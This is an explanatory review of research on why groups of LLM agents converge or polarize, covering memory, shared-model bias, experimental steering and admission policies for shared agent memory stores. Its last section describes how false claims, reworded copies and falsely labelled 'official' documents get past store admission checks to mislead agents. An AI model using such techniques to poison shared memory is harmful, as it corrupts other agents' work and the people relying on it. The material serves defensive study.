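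The larger the group, the more often the same word won. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", these were the results:

| Agents in the group | Runs in which "African" won |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

In a simple vote where each voter independently picks a word with probability 56%, the majority picks it 59% of the time with 3 voters, 66% with 11, 89% with 101 and more than 99.9% with 1,001. Similarly, a few lucky early games can decide which word a small group adopts, but in a large group the luck averages out and a slight bias toward one word decides the outcome.

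The vote explains only amplification, because it takes the tilt as given. Flint and colleagues therefore wrote an equation for an infinitely large group that includes memory:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after playing an agent with memory j. The first term covers agents that lose memory k by playing another game, and the second covers agents that acquire it. The equation contains no randomness, so a group that starts with empty memories always follows the same path.

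That path usually leads to consensus, but large groups of Llama agents never settled on either "less" or "more". According to the equation, both forms of consensus are unstable for these groups, so a group that comes close to either one moves away again. Agents that remember each other's choices and are rewarded for matching them therefore don't always reach consensus.

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer could therefore see varied outcomes when testing ten agents, then get the same outcome every time with a thousand. The pattern also appeared when agents gave short reasons for their choices, although Flint and colleagues have tested this less thoroughly. Each of their groups ran on a single model, and any agent could meet any other.

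### Remembering one's own opinion

In the naming game, an agent remembers both players' choices. Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead tested what happens when agents remember more of their own past opinions. Eighteen agents decided whether to give full, partial or no funding to an item, such as affordable housing, "destructive bombs" or a neutral "Thing A". In each of 90 exchanges, two agents read each other's opinion and updated their own. Agents in the basic version saw only the two current opinions, while those in the memory version also saw their own opinions from their previous two exchanges.

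When the agents had to choose one of the three options, most groups compromised on partial funding. Cisneros-Velarde ran 63 set-ups in which the agents didn't start in agreement, 20 times each. With Llama 3, all 20 runs ended in unanimous support for partial funding in 52 set-ups without the extra memory and in 42 with it. With Mistral 7B, adding the memory reduced the number from 61 to 46. This measure is strict, because a single run that ends differently excludes a set-up from the count.

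When agents could answer in their own words, the added memory helped opinions persist. In one set-up, 16 of the 18 Llama 3 agents started out in favour of full funding for Thing A. On average, 28% of the agents still supported it at the end with the added memory, compared with 7% without it. The agents sometimes referred to their previous opinions when justifying their new ones.

Consistency also made the agents less likely to reconsider a bad idea. When most Llama 3 agents started out in favour of fully funding the bombs, the share that ended up giving no funding was 83% without the extra memory and 68% with it. (These figures include agents that declined to name an amount.) The extra memory lowered this share for both models and all three starting distributions in the main comparison, although results varied widely between runs.

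The extra memory may have only delayed consensus. The run had 90 exchanges between 18 agents, so each agent took part in only ten on average, and they might have reached agreement with more.

### Richer memory, stronger camps

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues found that an agent's record of its own belief can also help divide a group. They rebuilt Wang and colleagues' earlier simulation of echo chambers so that they could change one part at a time. In their main version, agents posted, replied to, reposted and liked messages on a simulated social network, and regularly reported their beliefs.

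The agents had one of two kinds of memory. One summarised recent experiences and then merged them into a long-term memory, while the other only stored observations. In some runs, the prompt also included the opinion and belief each agent had last reported. This is a form of write-back, because the agent's own statement becomes input to its next one.

The table shows polarization (the variance of beliefs), neighbour correlation and disagreement (the average distance between neighbours' beliefs):

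| Model and memory | Polarization | Neighbour correlation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.13 | −0.20 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, richer, reminder | 2.99 | 0.41 | 2.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini, richer, no reminder | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simpler, reminder | 2.64 | 0.19 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simpler, no reminder | 2.39 | 0.12 | 2.32 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, richer, reminder | 2.61 | −0.11 | 2.84 |
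| Qwen3.5-4B, richer, no reminder | 2.49 | −0.11 | 2.69 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, simpler, reminder | 2.44 | 0.03 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, simpler, no reminder | 2.30 | 0.03 | 2.33 |

With GPT-4o-mini, polarization rose by 0.86 when agents had both the richer memory and the reminder, but by only 0.26 when they had neither. Neighbours also became more alike, as in an echo chamber. Agents with the richer memory changed their beliefs more than twice as much from one step to the next when they lacked the reminder, so the reminder seems to have stabilized their beliefs. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that the richer memory condenses repeated messages into a coherent story about the agent itself, which makes its later beliefs more consistent and more extreme.

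The Qwen agents' beliefs also spread out more with the richer memory and the reminder, but the agents didn't form camps of like-minded neighbours. With the richer memory, disagreement between neighbours rose above its starting level. The variance alone would make the two models look alike.

What agents read had at least as large an effect as how they remembered it. In a version closer to the original simulation, polarization rose to 2.72 when agents saw neighbours with similar beliefs and to 2.43 when they saw randomly chosen neighbours. It fell to 1.80 when they saw neighbours with opposing beliefs. However, the neighbour correlation was no lower with opposing neighbours (0.41) than with similar ones (0.38).

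Sarangi and colleagues present these experiments as demonstrations of their software rather than firm findings about polarization. They averaged results over only five runs for each GPT-4o-mini condition, and even the simpler agents had some memory.

### When memory unites a group and when it keeps camps apart

A small extension of DeGroot's averaging model, due to Friedkin and Johnsen, helps to reconcile these results. Each agent averages the opinions it hears, as before, but also gives some weight to the opinion it started with:

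new opinion = λ × average opinion heard + (1 − λ) × starting opinion

Suppose five agents start at −2 and five at +2, and every agent hears the whole group, including itself. The average is 0. If λ is 1, the agents ignore their starting opinions and all move to 0 after one round. If λ is 0.5, the two camps move to −1 and +1 and stay there, which reduces the standard deviation from 2.11 to 1.05.

If each agent instead looks back only at its latest opinion, the same weights put the camps at ±1 after one round, ±0.5 after two and ±0.25 after three. They still converge, but more slowly than without memory. An agent's record of its own opinions therefore keeps camps apart permanently only if the original opinion stays in the record and the program keeps retrieving it. A memory of the last two opinions, as in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, is closer to the case where memory only delays agreement.

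Camps can also last without any attachment to the past. If the agents at −2 hear only one another, their average stays at −2 whatever λ is. A recommendation system that shows agents similar views can have this effect. Retrieval might too, because an agent that searches its store with a query based on its current opinion will probably find records that agree with it, even if the store also holds records that disagree.

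Memory is therefore most likely to unite a group when agents recall others' choices from across the group and have a reason to match them, as in the naming game. Camps are most likely to persist when agents keep recalling their own earlier positions or the views of agents that already agree with them. Biases the model learned in training can override either tendency, as they did when Chuang and colleagues' agents gave up the claim that global warming is a hoax.

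Averaging can't fully explain the growing polarization that Sarangi and colleagues measured. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, as in DeGroot's, no opinion can move outside the group's starting range, and the spread of opinions doesn't grow in either example.

### Moving past every starting position

Groups can end up at a position that no member stated at the start, and averaging can sometimes explain this. When half of Cisneros-Velarde's Llama 3 agents started out in favour of full funding for Thing A and half in favour of none, 82% supported partial funding at the end (62% with the extra memory). Partial funding lies between the two original positions, so an averaging model allows it.

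In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and give a probability for each of their top five candidates. For five more rounds, each agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, confidence in the right diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Averaging could not have produced this result, because 0.93 was higher than any agent's initial estimate.

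To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent a hidden anchor b, a position that keeps pulling it whatever its neighbour says:

new x = x − α(x − neighbour's x) − β(x − b)

Suppose all three agents start at 0.60 and have anchors at 0.95 (an invented figure), and let β be 0.34, the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated for Llama. The agents always agree, so the middle term stays at zero, but their shared estimate still rises to 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35 = 0.72 after one round and to 0.91 after five.

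The effect was strong only in Llama, where confidence in the right diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. With a threshold of 0.02, all three models exceeded the starting range in about 75% of runs. The anchor equation predicted unseen runs much better than simple averaging for Llama, but slightly worse on average for Qwen and far worse for gpt-oss.

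Moving further didn't make the agents more accurate. Llama's groups ended on the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

Pokharel and Dantu interpret the anchor as the model's internal belief, but they inferred it from the agents' answers without measuring anything inside the model. An echo effect could produce the same pattern. An agent that reports 60% confidence in a diagnosis might become more confident after seeing a neighbour give the same one, even though both agents ran on the same model and read the same symptoms. To help separate these explanations, each agent could reconsider its answer several times alone. If its confidence rose just as much, the neighbour's agreement would not be the cause.

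### Moltbook and the problem of human authors

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to found a religion, debate their own consciousness and issue manifestos against humanity. The number of agents who shared a view there would be evidence of convergence outside the laboratory only if the agents had formed those views themselves.

Li (*The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026) tried to separate agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. The software behind most of these agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so posts at irregular times suggest that a person prompted the agent. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours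 give about 1.7.

Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1.0). None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, clearly began with an autonomous agent.

The timing test can't establish who wrote a post. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also post irregularly because someone mentioned it, a failed request had to be retried, or its owner's laptop shut down. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular posters returned first. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so their earlier return shows that these agents had attentive owners, but attentive owners don't necessarily write the posts. Signs of human involvement in the posts' content, such as promotional language, were not significantly linked to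 their timing.

Posting on a regular schedule doesn't show that an agent's opinions are its own. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent could post on schedule for weeks while repeating what its owner wrote on the first day.

Counts of posts or agents would also be misleading. Four accounts produced 32% of all the comments in Li's data, and earlier research that Li cites found that about a third of messages were copies of viral templates. Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that they belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per account, so agents that agree may simply have the same owner.

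## Whether memory, the model or the experiment causes convergence

Agents on Moltbook may agree because one person owns them. In a laboratory, one team of researchers chooses the model, writes the characters and words the questions, so agreement there can also have causes other than contact between the agents. There are three main explanations:

- Memory: agents store what they hear from one another, and what they later retrieve changes their views.
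- Shared model: agents run on the same language model, so they would agree even if they never communicated.
- Set-up: the prompts, answer options or rules of the simulation push agents towards the result.

Each explanation predicts something different when an experimenter changes one part of the simulation:

| Test | Memory | Shared model | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the agents | They stay apart | They agree anyway | They agree anyway, unless the prompt only affects how they treat messages |
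| Erase their memories | They return to the views they would hold alone | No change | No change |
| Swap memories with a group that reached the opposite view | They adopt the other group's view | No change | No change |
| Mix different models | Agreement spreads across models | Each model keeps its own view | All the models agree |
| Reword the prompts | Little change | Little change | The agreement weakens or moves |

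No single test can show whether memory, the model or the experiment causes convergence. If a prompt tells agents to believe whatever they hear often, isolating them removes the agreement and makes memory look responsible. Mixing models may not rule out the model as the cause, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Agents can also influence one another through messages that are still in the prompt, without storing anything, so only erasing or swapping memories tests whether stored records matter. When Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between pairs of agents, behaviour moved most of the way towards the donor's, but they didn't test whether a group's agreement moves in the same way.

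### Agreement that needs no memory

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) estimated how much of an opinion change comes from the other speaker and how much from the model. Two agents on the same model started with assigned opinions between −2 and +2 and argued for five rounds about one of twelve topics, such as climate change or whether pizza is better than sushi. In simplified form, their equation matches Pokharel and Dantu's, with the model's default opinion on the topic as the anchor. In each round, an agent moves a fraction α of the way towards its partner's opinion and a fraction β of the way towards the default. The full equation adds a tendency to agree with any statement and a pull towards the opening speaker's view, and all these effects can fade over time.

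Suppose two agents start at −2 and +2, the default is +1, α is 0.2 and β is 0.5 (invented figures). After one round they are at 0.3 and 0.7. If they ignored each other (α = 0), they would be at −0.5 and 1.5. The gap between them shrinks from 4 to 0.4 when they influence each other and to 2 when they don't, so the default alone closes half of it. Their average rises from 0 to 0.5 in both cases, because equal influence moves the agents the same distance in opposite directions. In this model, a shift in the average therefore comes from the default.

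For most of the six models Brockers and colleagues tested, the default had the strongest effect, followed by the partner's opinion. The default also largely matched what the model said when asked alone, which fits Chuang and colleagues' finding that agents moved towards the facts without talking. Brockers and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of one model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages with different opinions about climate change, and the default moved towards the opinions in the messages. This is strong evidence for the shared-model explanation, at least in conversations between two agents on mostly small models.

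In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) found that opinions in networks of agents became less varied even when no campaign tried to persuade them. The agents read one another's posts, so contact could be the cause. But in a pilot where the agents chose their own opening opinions, they all hedged so much that every opinion scored exactly 0, so they agreed completely before reading anything. Nasim and Fay then assigned the starting attitudes, so the disagreement in their main experiment came from the set-up.

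Contact between agents has an effect of its own. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) had five GPT-4o agents with different characters repeatedly judge workplace gender stereotypes, and in some rounds showed them the average of the others' answers. Each agent's answers then moved about 20% less from its previous position than isolated agents' answers did. The previous positions of the agents in contact already included some of the group's view. The effect disappeared when Liu removed the communication or replaced the group's average with irrelevant Wikipedia text. However, the prompts also repeated each agent's own last answer, so part of the effect may come from agents staying consistent with themselves.

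Liu found that the effect did not build up over time and ended as soon as the others' answers were no longer in the prompt. These agents had no memory store from which to retrieve the answers later. A memory store could put them back into the prompt after the conversation, so erasing memories is an informative test of whether memory causes convergence.

Adding memory doesn't always change what a group does. In *DPBench* (2026), five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents competed for shared resources and got stuck in 90% of runs without memory and 85% when they could see the last three steps. With only 20 runs in the memory condition, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

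### What happened when researchers removed the steering

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, is the broadest test so far of whether the experiment's set-up causes convergence. It proposes six principles, first published in 2025, for simulations used to support claims about human society, and audits 576 studies from 350 papers against them. The table's last column shows how many studies met each principle, excluding those that reported too little to judge.

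| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, such as jobs, values or personalities | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
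| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with data on real people, not just a theoretical model | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six principles, and 91.1% broke at least one. In an earlier pilot, 35 of 39 papers broke at least one.

Some of these percentages are uncertain because language models judged whether prompts steered the agents, and the models agreed only moderately with human judges (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models often counted an assigned personality as steering when the humans didn't, so the true share that met minimal control may be higher. The rule for profiles is lenient. A hundred copies of one model with different job titles would pass, so a good score on profiles doesn't rule out the shared-model explanation.

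Zhou and colleagues also reran five published experiments:

| Subject | Main change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt | Groups that fit the theory of social balance ("the enemy of my enemy is my friend") fell from 61% to 34% |
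| A message passed along 15 agents | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message's meaning changed faster |
| Following the majority | A discussion replaced a count of other agents' answers | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents chose friends after talking to them, not by how many friends they had | A few agents still gathered many friends |

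The fake-news rerun is the clearest evidence that a set-up can cause convergence, because it changed only one instruction and the difference persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. But without that instruction, a third of the agents still believed the news. Zhou and colleagues' claim that reported effects "often vanish or reverse" is too strong for these five results.

Some of the other reruns changed more than the steering. An agent that has to work out the majority view from a discussion may follow it less often because that view is harder to see. In the study of friends and enemies, Zhou and colleagues did test three principles separately. Hiding the experiment's purpose lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, and using varied characters lowered it by 14. Interaction alone had almost no effect.

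### Why paraphrasing doesn't test memory

Many studies of rumours tell each agent to rephrase a message and pass it on, as in Perez and colleagues' telephone-game chains. In their audit, Zhou and colleagues count this as a failure to test memory. People who pass on a rumour have usually absorbed it, combined it with what they already believed and forgotten some of it. An agent that paraphrases has the whole message in its prompt, so it has nothing to remember, and any distortion comes from the rewriting. A study also fails the audit's memory principle if each agent acts only once, as in a simple chain.

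The audit provides little evidence about what memory does. A study can pass by keeping the full transcript in the prompt, without selecting or summarizing any of it. The rerun of the message chain removed the accuracy instruction but, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, added no memory. Memory also wasn't among the three principles they tested separately.

### A hundred agents with frozen opinions

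Design choices that look harmless can matter as much as an obvious flaw, such as instructing agents to show confirmation bias. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested several such choices in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026). One experiment used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their character description was a bullet list instead of a paragraph. The same change shifted DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation rate by about one point.

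In their other experiment, 100 agents discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each had a fixed opinion from −2 to +2. For 15 rounds, active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours in a network and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues measured the echo chamber by stance assortativity, which compares the share of replies and reposts between agents of the same opinion group with the share expected by chance:

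assortativity = (actual share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

With two equally active groups, the expected share of replies and reposts that stay within a group is 50%. If the actual share is 90%, assortativity is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Assortativity could rise from 0 to 0.8 without any agent changing its opinion. No agent could change its opinion in this experiment, because the program held every opinion constant and the prompt included an instruction not to change it. The echo chamber is therefore a pattern in who responds to whom, and hostile replies count the same as friendly ones.

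With GPT-5.2, the starting network had a large effect on assortativity, which rose from 0.142 to 0.247 and then 0.287 as more of the initial links joined agents with similar opinions. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters of regulation instead of opponents raised the share of responses within groups from 69% to 76%, but had no significant effect on assortativity. Showing agents up to ten posts instead of five raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. Neither doubling the memory window from two rounds to four nor making agents active more often had a significant effect.

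In October, the same team published a follow-up with four models, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026). The table shows how much each change raised or lowered assortativity, with an asterisk for statistically significant results:

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory window of 4 rounds, not 2 | −0.009 | +0.063* | +0.080* | +0.092* |
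| Chance of being active 0.5, not 0.3 | +0.068* | +0.103* | +0.108* | +0.107* |
| Up to 10 posts shown, not 5 | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015* | +0.008 |
| Character described in prose, not a list | −0.194* | −0.002 | −0.035* | −0.023 |

The longer memory window therefore strengthened the echo chamber in three of the four models, and the May result for GPT-5.2 doesn't generalise. Two other results for GPT-5.2 changed between the studies. The number of posts shown no longer mattered, and the chance of being active now did. The follow-up compared matched pairs of runs, which can reveal smaller effects, but that doesn't explain why the effect of showing more posts fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

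The "memory" in this experiment is also very limited, because the prompt contains the agent's profile and its neighbours' recent posts but no record of the agent's own past. The window seems to determine only how old a visible post can be. With eight neighbours on average, each active 30% of the time, an agent would have at most 8 × 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 new posts to see over two rounds and 9.6 over four. A longer window may simply give agents more like-minded posts to answer. If fewer than five posts are usually available, that would also explain why raising the limit from five to ten has little effect. Sarangi and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to belief, because their agents could change their minds and became more polarized with a richer memory.

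### Whether the agents need to resemble people

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that language-model agents would often explain human societies poorly even without their technical faults. A model explains by leaving things out, but these agents produce long conversations that obscure the cause of an outcome. As an example, they imagine rebuilding a standard model of how new products spread, in which one step often represents a year. If two agents talk once per step, one conversation has to represent a year of contact. The modeller then has to cut the small talk, add a memory and instruct the agents to use it, which gradually brings back the rules the agents were supposed to replace.

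Defenders of simulation reply that researchers can study the agents themselves. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that societies of AI agents are not merely simulations of human ones. If deployed agents copy one another's errors, the consequences are real whether or not people would have made the same mistakes. Nasim and Fay view their own agents this way, and Zhou and colleagues exempt studies of machine groups from their principles.

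This reply is convincing, but it changes which explanations count as flaws. In a study that uses agents to learn about people, agreement caused by a shared model is an error, but a company whose product runs a thousand copies of one model needs to know about it. Similarly, an instruction to show confirmation bias spoils a study of spontaneous behaviour, but would be worth testing if a real product used it.

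The agents in such a study must still resemble the ones companies deploy, with similar models, memories, prompts and tasks. Smallville's characters ran on a 2023 model and chatted about a party, so they are weak evidence about current agents that write software. Lee and colleagues argue that no valid society of AI agents exists yet. They require individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and large scale, and they say Smallville lacked individual objectives and scale. It also remains important that the agents cannot detect the test, because a model that detects one may behave differently at work.

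### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Suppose groups of ten agents rate, from −2 to +2, whether Ana's town should pay for shutters on its shops. In half the groups, seven agents start at +2 and three at −1. In the other half, seven start at −2 and three at +1. The starting ratings in every group have a variance of 2.1.

Each agent gives its opinion ten times. Before each answer, agents in talking groups read a message from another member, while isolated agents read an unrelated text of the same length. Half the groups of each kind have a memory that stores everything the agent reads and writes. The others see only their character description, their latest opinion and the new text. The final variances might be as follows (invented figures):

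| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Talking | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Among isolated agents without memory, the variance falls by 1.0, which must be due to the model or the set-up. Talking without memory lowers it by another 0.3. Adding memory lowers it by a further 0.6 in groups that talk but raises it by 0.1 among isolated agents. Memory therefore adds 0.7 to the effect of talking, which is the comparison that tests the memory explanation.

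To separate the model's effect from the set-up's, the experimenter repeats all four conditions with a second model and with several neutral versions of the prompts, which could turn the character descriptions into lists or reverse the order of the answers. The shared model is responsible if the isolated agents' final average changes with the model but not the wording, and the set-up is responsible if it changes with the wording in the same way for both models. The experimenter also has to test the reworded prompts on the talking groups, because some wording affects only how agents treat messages.

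A second model from another company might have the same default opinion, so a better choice is a copy of the first model fine-tuned towards the opposite opinion, as Brockers and colleagues did with Mixtral. The experimenter can also put agents running both versions in one group. If the agents are still divided by version after talking, their default opinions are stronger than their influence on one another.

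The last step tests whether memory maintains the agreement. After the tenth round, the program removes each agent's latest opinion from its prompt and repeats the question. Some agents keep their memories, some lose them, and some receive the memories of a group that ended on the opposite side. If memory maintains the agreement, agents with swapped memories will answer like the group those memories came from, and agents with erased memories will answer like agents that never talked. If every group ends on the same side whatever its starting majority, the swap is impossible, but that result would itself suggest that discussion didn't decide the outcome.

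The experimenter should also log every retrieval and run the conditions in random order. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes earlier tests by the same team in which the program wrote memories but never read them, so neither version used memory. The supposed memory version also ran first in all eight pairs, while the system became about 3.5 times slower over several days.

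## Deciding what may enter a store that many agents read

Working agents also share stores of observations and lessons so that each agent doesn't have to learn everything itself, but a wrong record can affect real work. Suppose several coding agents maintain the software of an online shop. An old project note describes the checkout test as unreliable, meaning that it sometimes fails even when the code is fine. A developer has since repaired the test, but the note is still there. Five agents read it during different tasks, and each proposes adding its claim to the shared store. A sixth agent runs the test 50 times, gets the same result every time and proposes recording that. If the store accepts the five records, an agent that later breaks the checkout page may see the test fail and ignore the failure.

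Whether the five records enter depends on the store's admission policy. There are six common kinds:

| Policy | How it decides | The five records about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | Accepts every proposal | All enter |
| Count votes | Accepts a claim with more support than opposition | Enter, five against one |
| Merge near-copies | Counts similar texts as one source and requires two sources | Stay out if worded alike, enter if reworded |
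| Check consistency | Compares the claim with the text it cites | Enter, because the note does say so |
| Ask a model to judge | A language model reads the claim, its source and the store | Depends on the model |
| Require an authoritative source | Accepts only claims that cite an official type of document | Stay out, unless the note is labelled as official |

A useful policy has to accept the sixth agent's record as well as keep out the old note. A policy that rejected everything would keep the note out, but the agents would then learn nothing from one another.

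### What each policy let through

Li, Wang and colleagues compared such policies in their Correlated Promotion Benchmark, where an agent called the consumer answers a question using only the shared store. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the four models. The last column covers only scenarios that had a true answer to find.

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Consumer gave a false answer | Consumer gave the true answer |
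|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Count votes | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Merge near-copies, require two sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Ask a model to judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Require an authoritative source | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The vote in this benchmark counts the documents a claim cites rather than the agents that repeat it. One supporting document is enough to admit a claim if nothing visible contradicts it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote rejected 89% of false claims, because most cited no source. But the consumer's false answers fell only from 47% to 45%, because at least one false claim still entered the store in most of the affected scenarios. The share of false claims that a policy rejects is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects readers.

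The rule that merges near-copies and requires two sources rejected true claims more often than false ones. In the benchmark's 60 basic scenarios, it accepted no claims. This is probably because most claims arrived with only one source, since agents received different documents and could cite only those they had seen. A policy that held such claims until another agent supported them might lose fewer true claims, but it would still need a way to tell whether that agent had copied the claim.

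Many memory systems merge near-copies only to keep the store tidy, without requiring a second source. *Agentsensus* (2026), a shared memory for agents that write stories together, compares each new statement with the whole store and passes the closest matches to a language model. If the model finds an equivalent record, the program keeps the shorter text and lists both agents as owners. The five records about the checkout test could become one record with five owners, which a reader might mistake for five independent sources. The shorter text is also more likely to be missing words like "according to an old note".

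When Llama's agents added claims in the benchmark, the memory product mem0 merged 86% of them into existing records. The consumer's false answers fell only from 47% to 41%, and with Qwen3.5-9B they rose from 45% to 51%. Merging made the stores smaller but left the false claims in them.

The results for model judges varied most. Qwen accepted every claim, and Gemma accepted nearly all of them. With Claude Opus 5 as judge, false answers fell from 44% to 19%, but true answers also fell, from 73% to 40%. Llama did better, cutting false answers from 47% to 22% while true answers rose from 68% to 78%. On a separate set of 400 prepared cases, Claude accepted 7.7% of the claims it should have withheld, compared with 23% to 29% for the other three models. It still had the lowest overall accuracy, 41%, because it withheld so many good claims.

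*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports experiments in which agents read one shared feed. Acceptance of rumours stayed above 50% under both majority voting and review by a judge, even though the judge could read the original material.

Requiring an authoritative source gave the fewest false answers of any policy that still let the consumer answer most questions. The consumer found the true answer 90% of the time in the two groups of scenarios where an official document supported it. In a third group, the policy accepted nothing and the consumer never answered correctly. This is a serious drawback for coding agents, since much of what they learn about a project isn't in any official document.

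### Reworded copies and false labels

Li, Wang and colleagues also gave one agent a false document together with a copy of it. The copy was either word for word, reworded, or reworded and labelled as an official register document. These are the percentages of runs in which the consumer then gave the false answer:

| Policy | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with an official label |
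|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Count votes | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Ask a model to judge | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Merge near-copies, require two sources | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Require an authoritative source | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The two-source rule stopped every word-for-word copy but missed most reworded ones, because it recognises copies by their wording. The source-type rule stopped both kinds unless they carried an official label, because it checks for the label rather than for copying. In the shop's project, somebody could defeat it by moving the old note into the folder for official documentation.

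*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models also give evidence more or less weight depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the text authenticates that source. Anyone who controls the text can therefore make it more influential by naming a source that models weight more heavily. It would be safer for the program that fetches a document to label its source, so that the agent proposing a claim can't choose the label.

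Li, Wang and colleagues tested a version of the two-source rule that compares meaning instead of wording, treating two texts as copies if each implies the other. With the two models they tried, false answers fell to 10% for reworded copies and 15% for those with an official label. But two agents that each test the checkout page may also write sentences with the same meaning, and merging them loses a real second observation. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes this mistake and the opposite one, where treating a repetition as a new observation can count evidence twice.

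### Detecting copies by their mistakes

Database researchers faced the same problem with websites that copy one another without attribution. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposes detecting copying through shared mistakes. There is usually one right value and many wrong ones, so two sources that make the same mistakes have probably copied, while agreement on the right value is weaker evidence of copying.

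In one example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 gets all five right. Source 3 gets three wrong, and Sources 4 and 5 copy from it, so a majority vote is wrong about three of the five people.

Let ε be the chance that a source gets a value wrong on its own, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the chance that a copier copies a given value. Rearranged as odds, their formula is

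odds of copying = prior odds × Tᵗ × Fᶠ × Dᵈ

where t is the number of true values the two sources share, f the number of false values they share and d the number of values on which they differ. The three factors are

T = (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε), F = (cn + ε − cε)/ε and D = 1 − c

Suppose ε is 0.2, n is 10, c is 0.8 and the prior odds of copying are 1 to 4 (invented figures). Each shared true value then multiplies the odds by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 40, and each difference divides them by 5. Sources 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones:

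(1/4) × 1.2² × 40³ ≈ 23,000, so they almost certainly copied.

Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and differ on two:

(1/4) × 1.2³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.017, a probability of copying of about 2%.

The calculation requires knowing which values are false, and finding the false values requires knowing who copied. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two until the results stop changing. A source that copies from one other source still gets 1 − c of a vote, because it may have found some values itself. If c is 0.8, one original and four copiers count as 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 votes instead of 5.

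This method needs many claims to compare, and five agents that have only the checkout note in common provide just one. Agents that run on the same model could also make the same mistakes without copying. The method would wrongly classify those mistakes as copied, but giving the agents' votes less weight would still be right, because their errors aren't independent.

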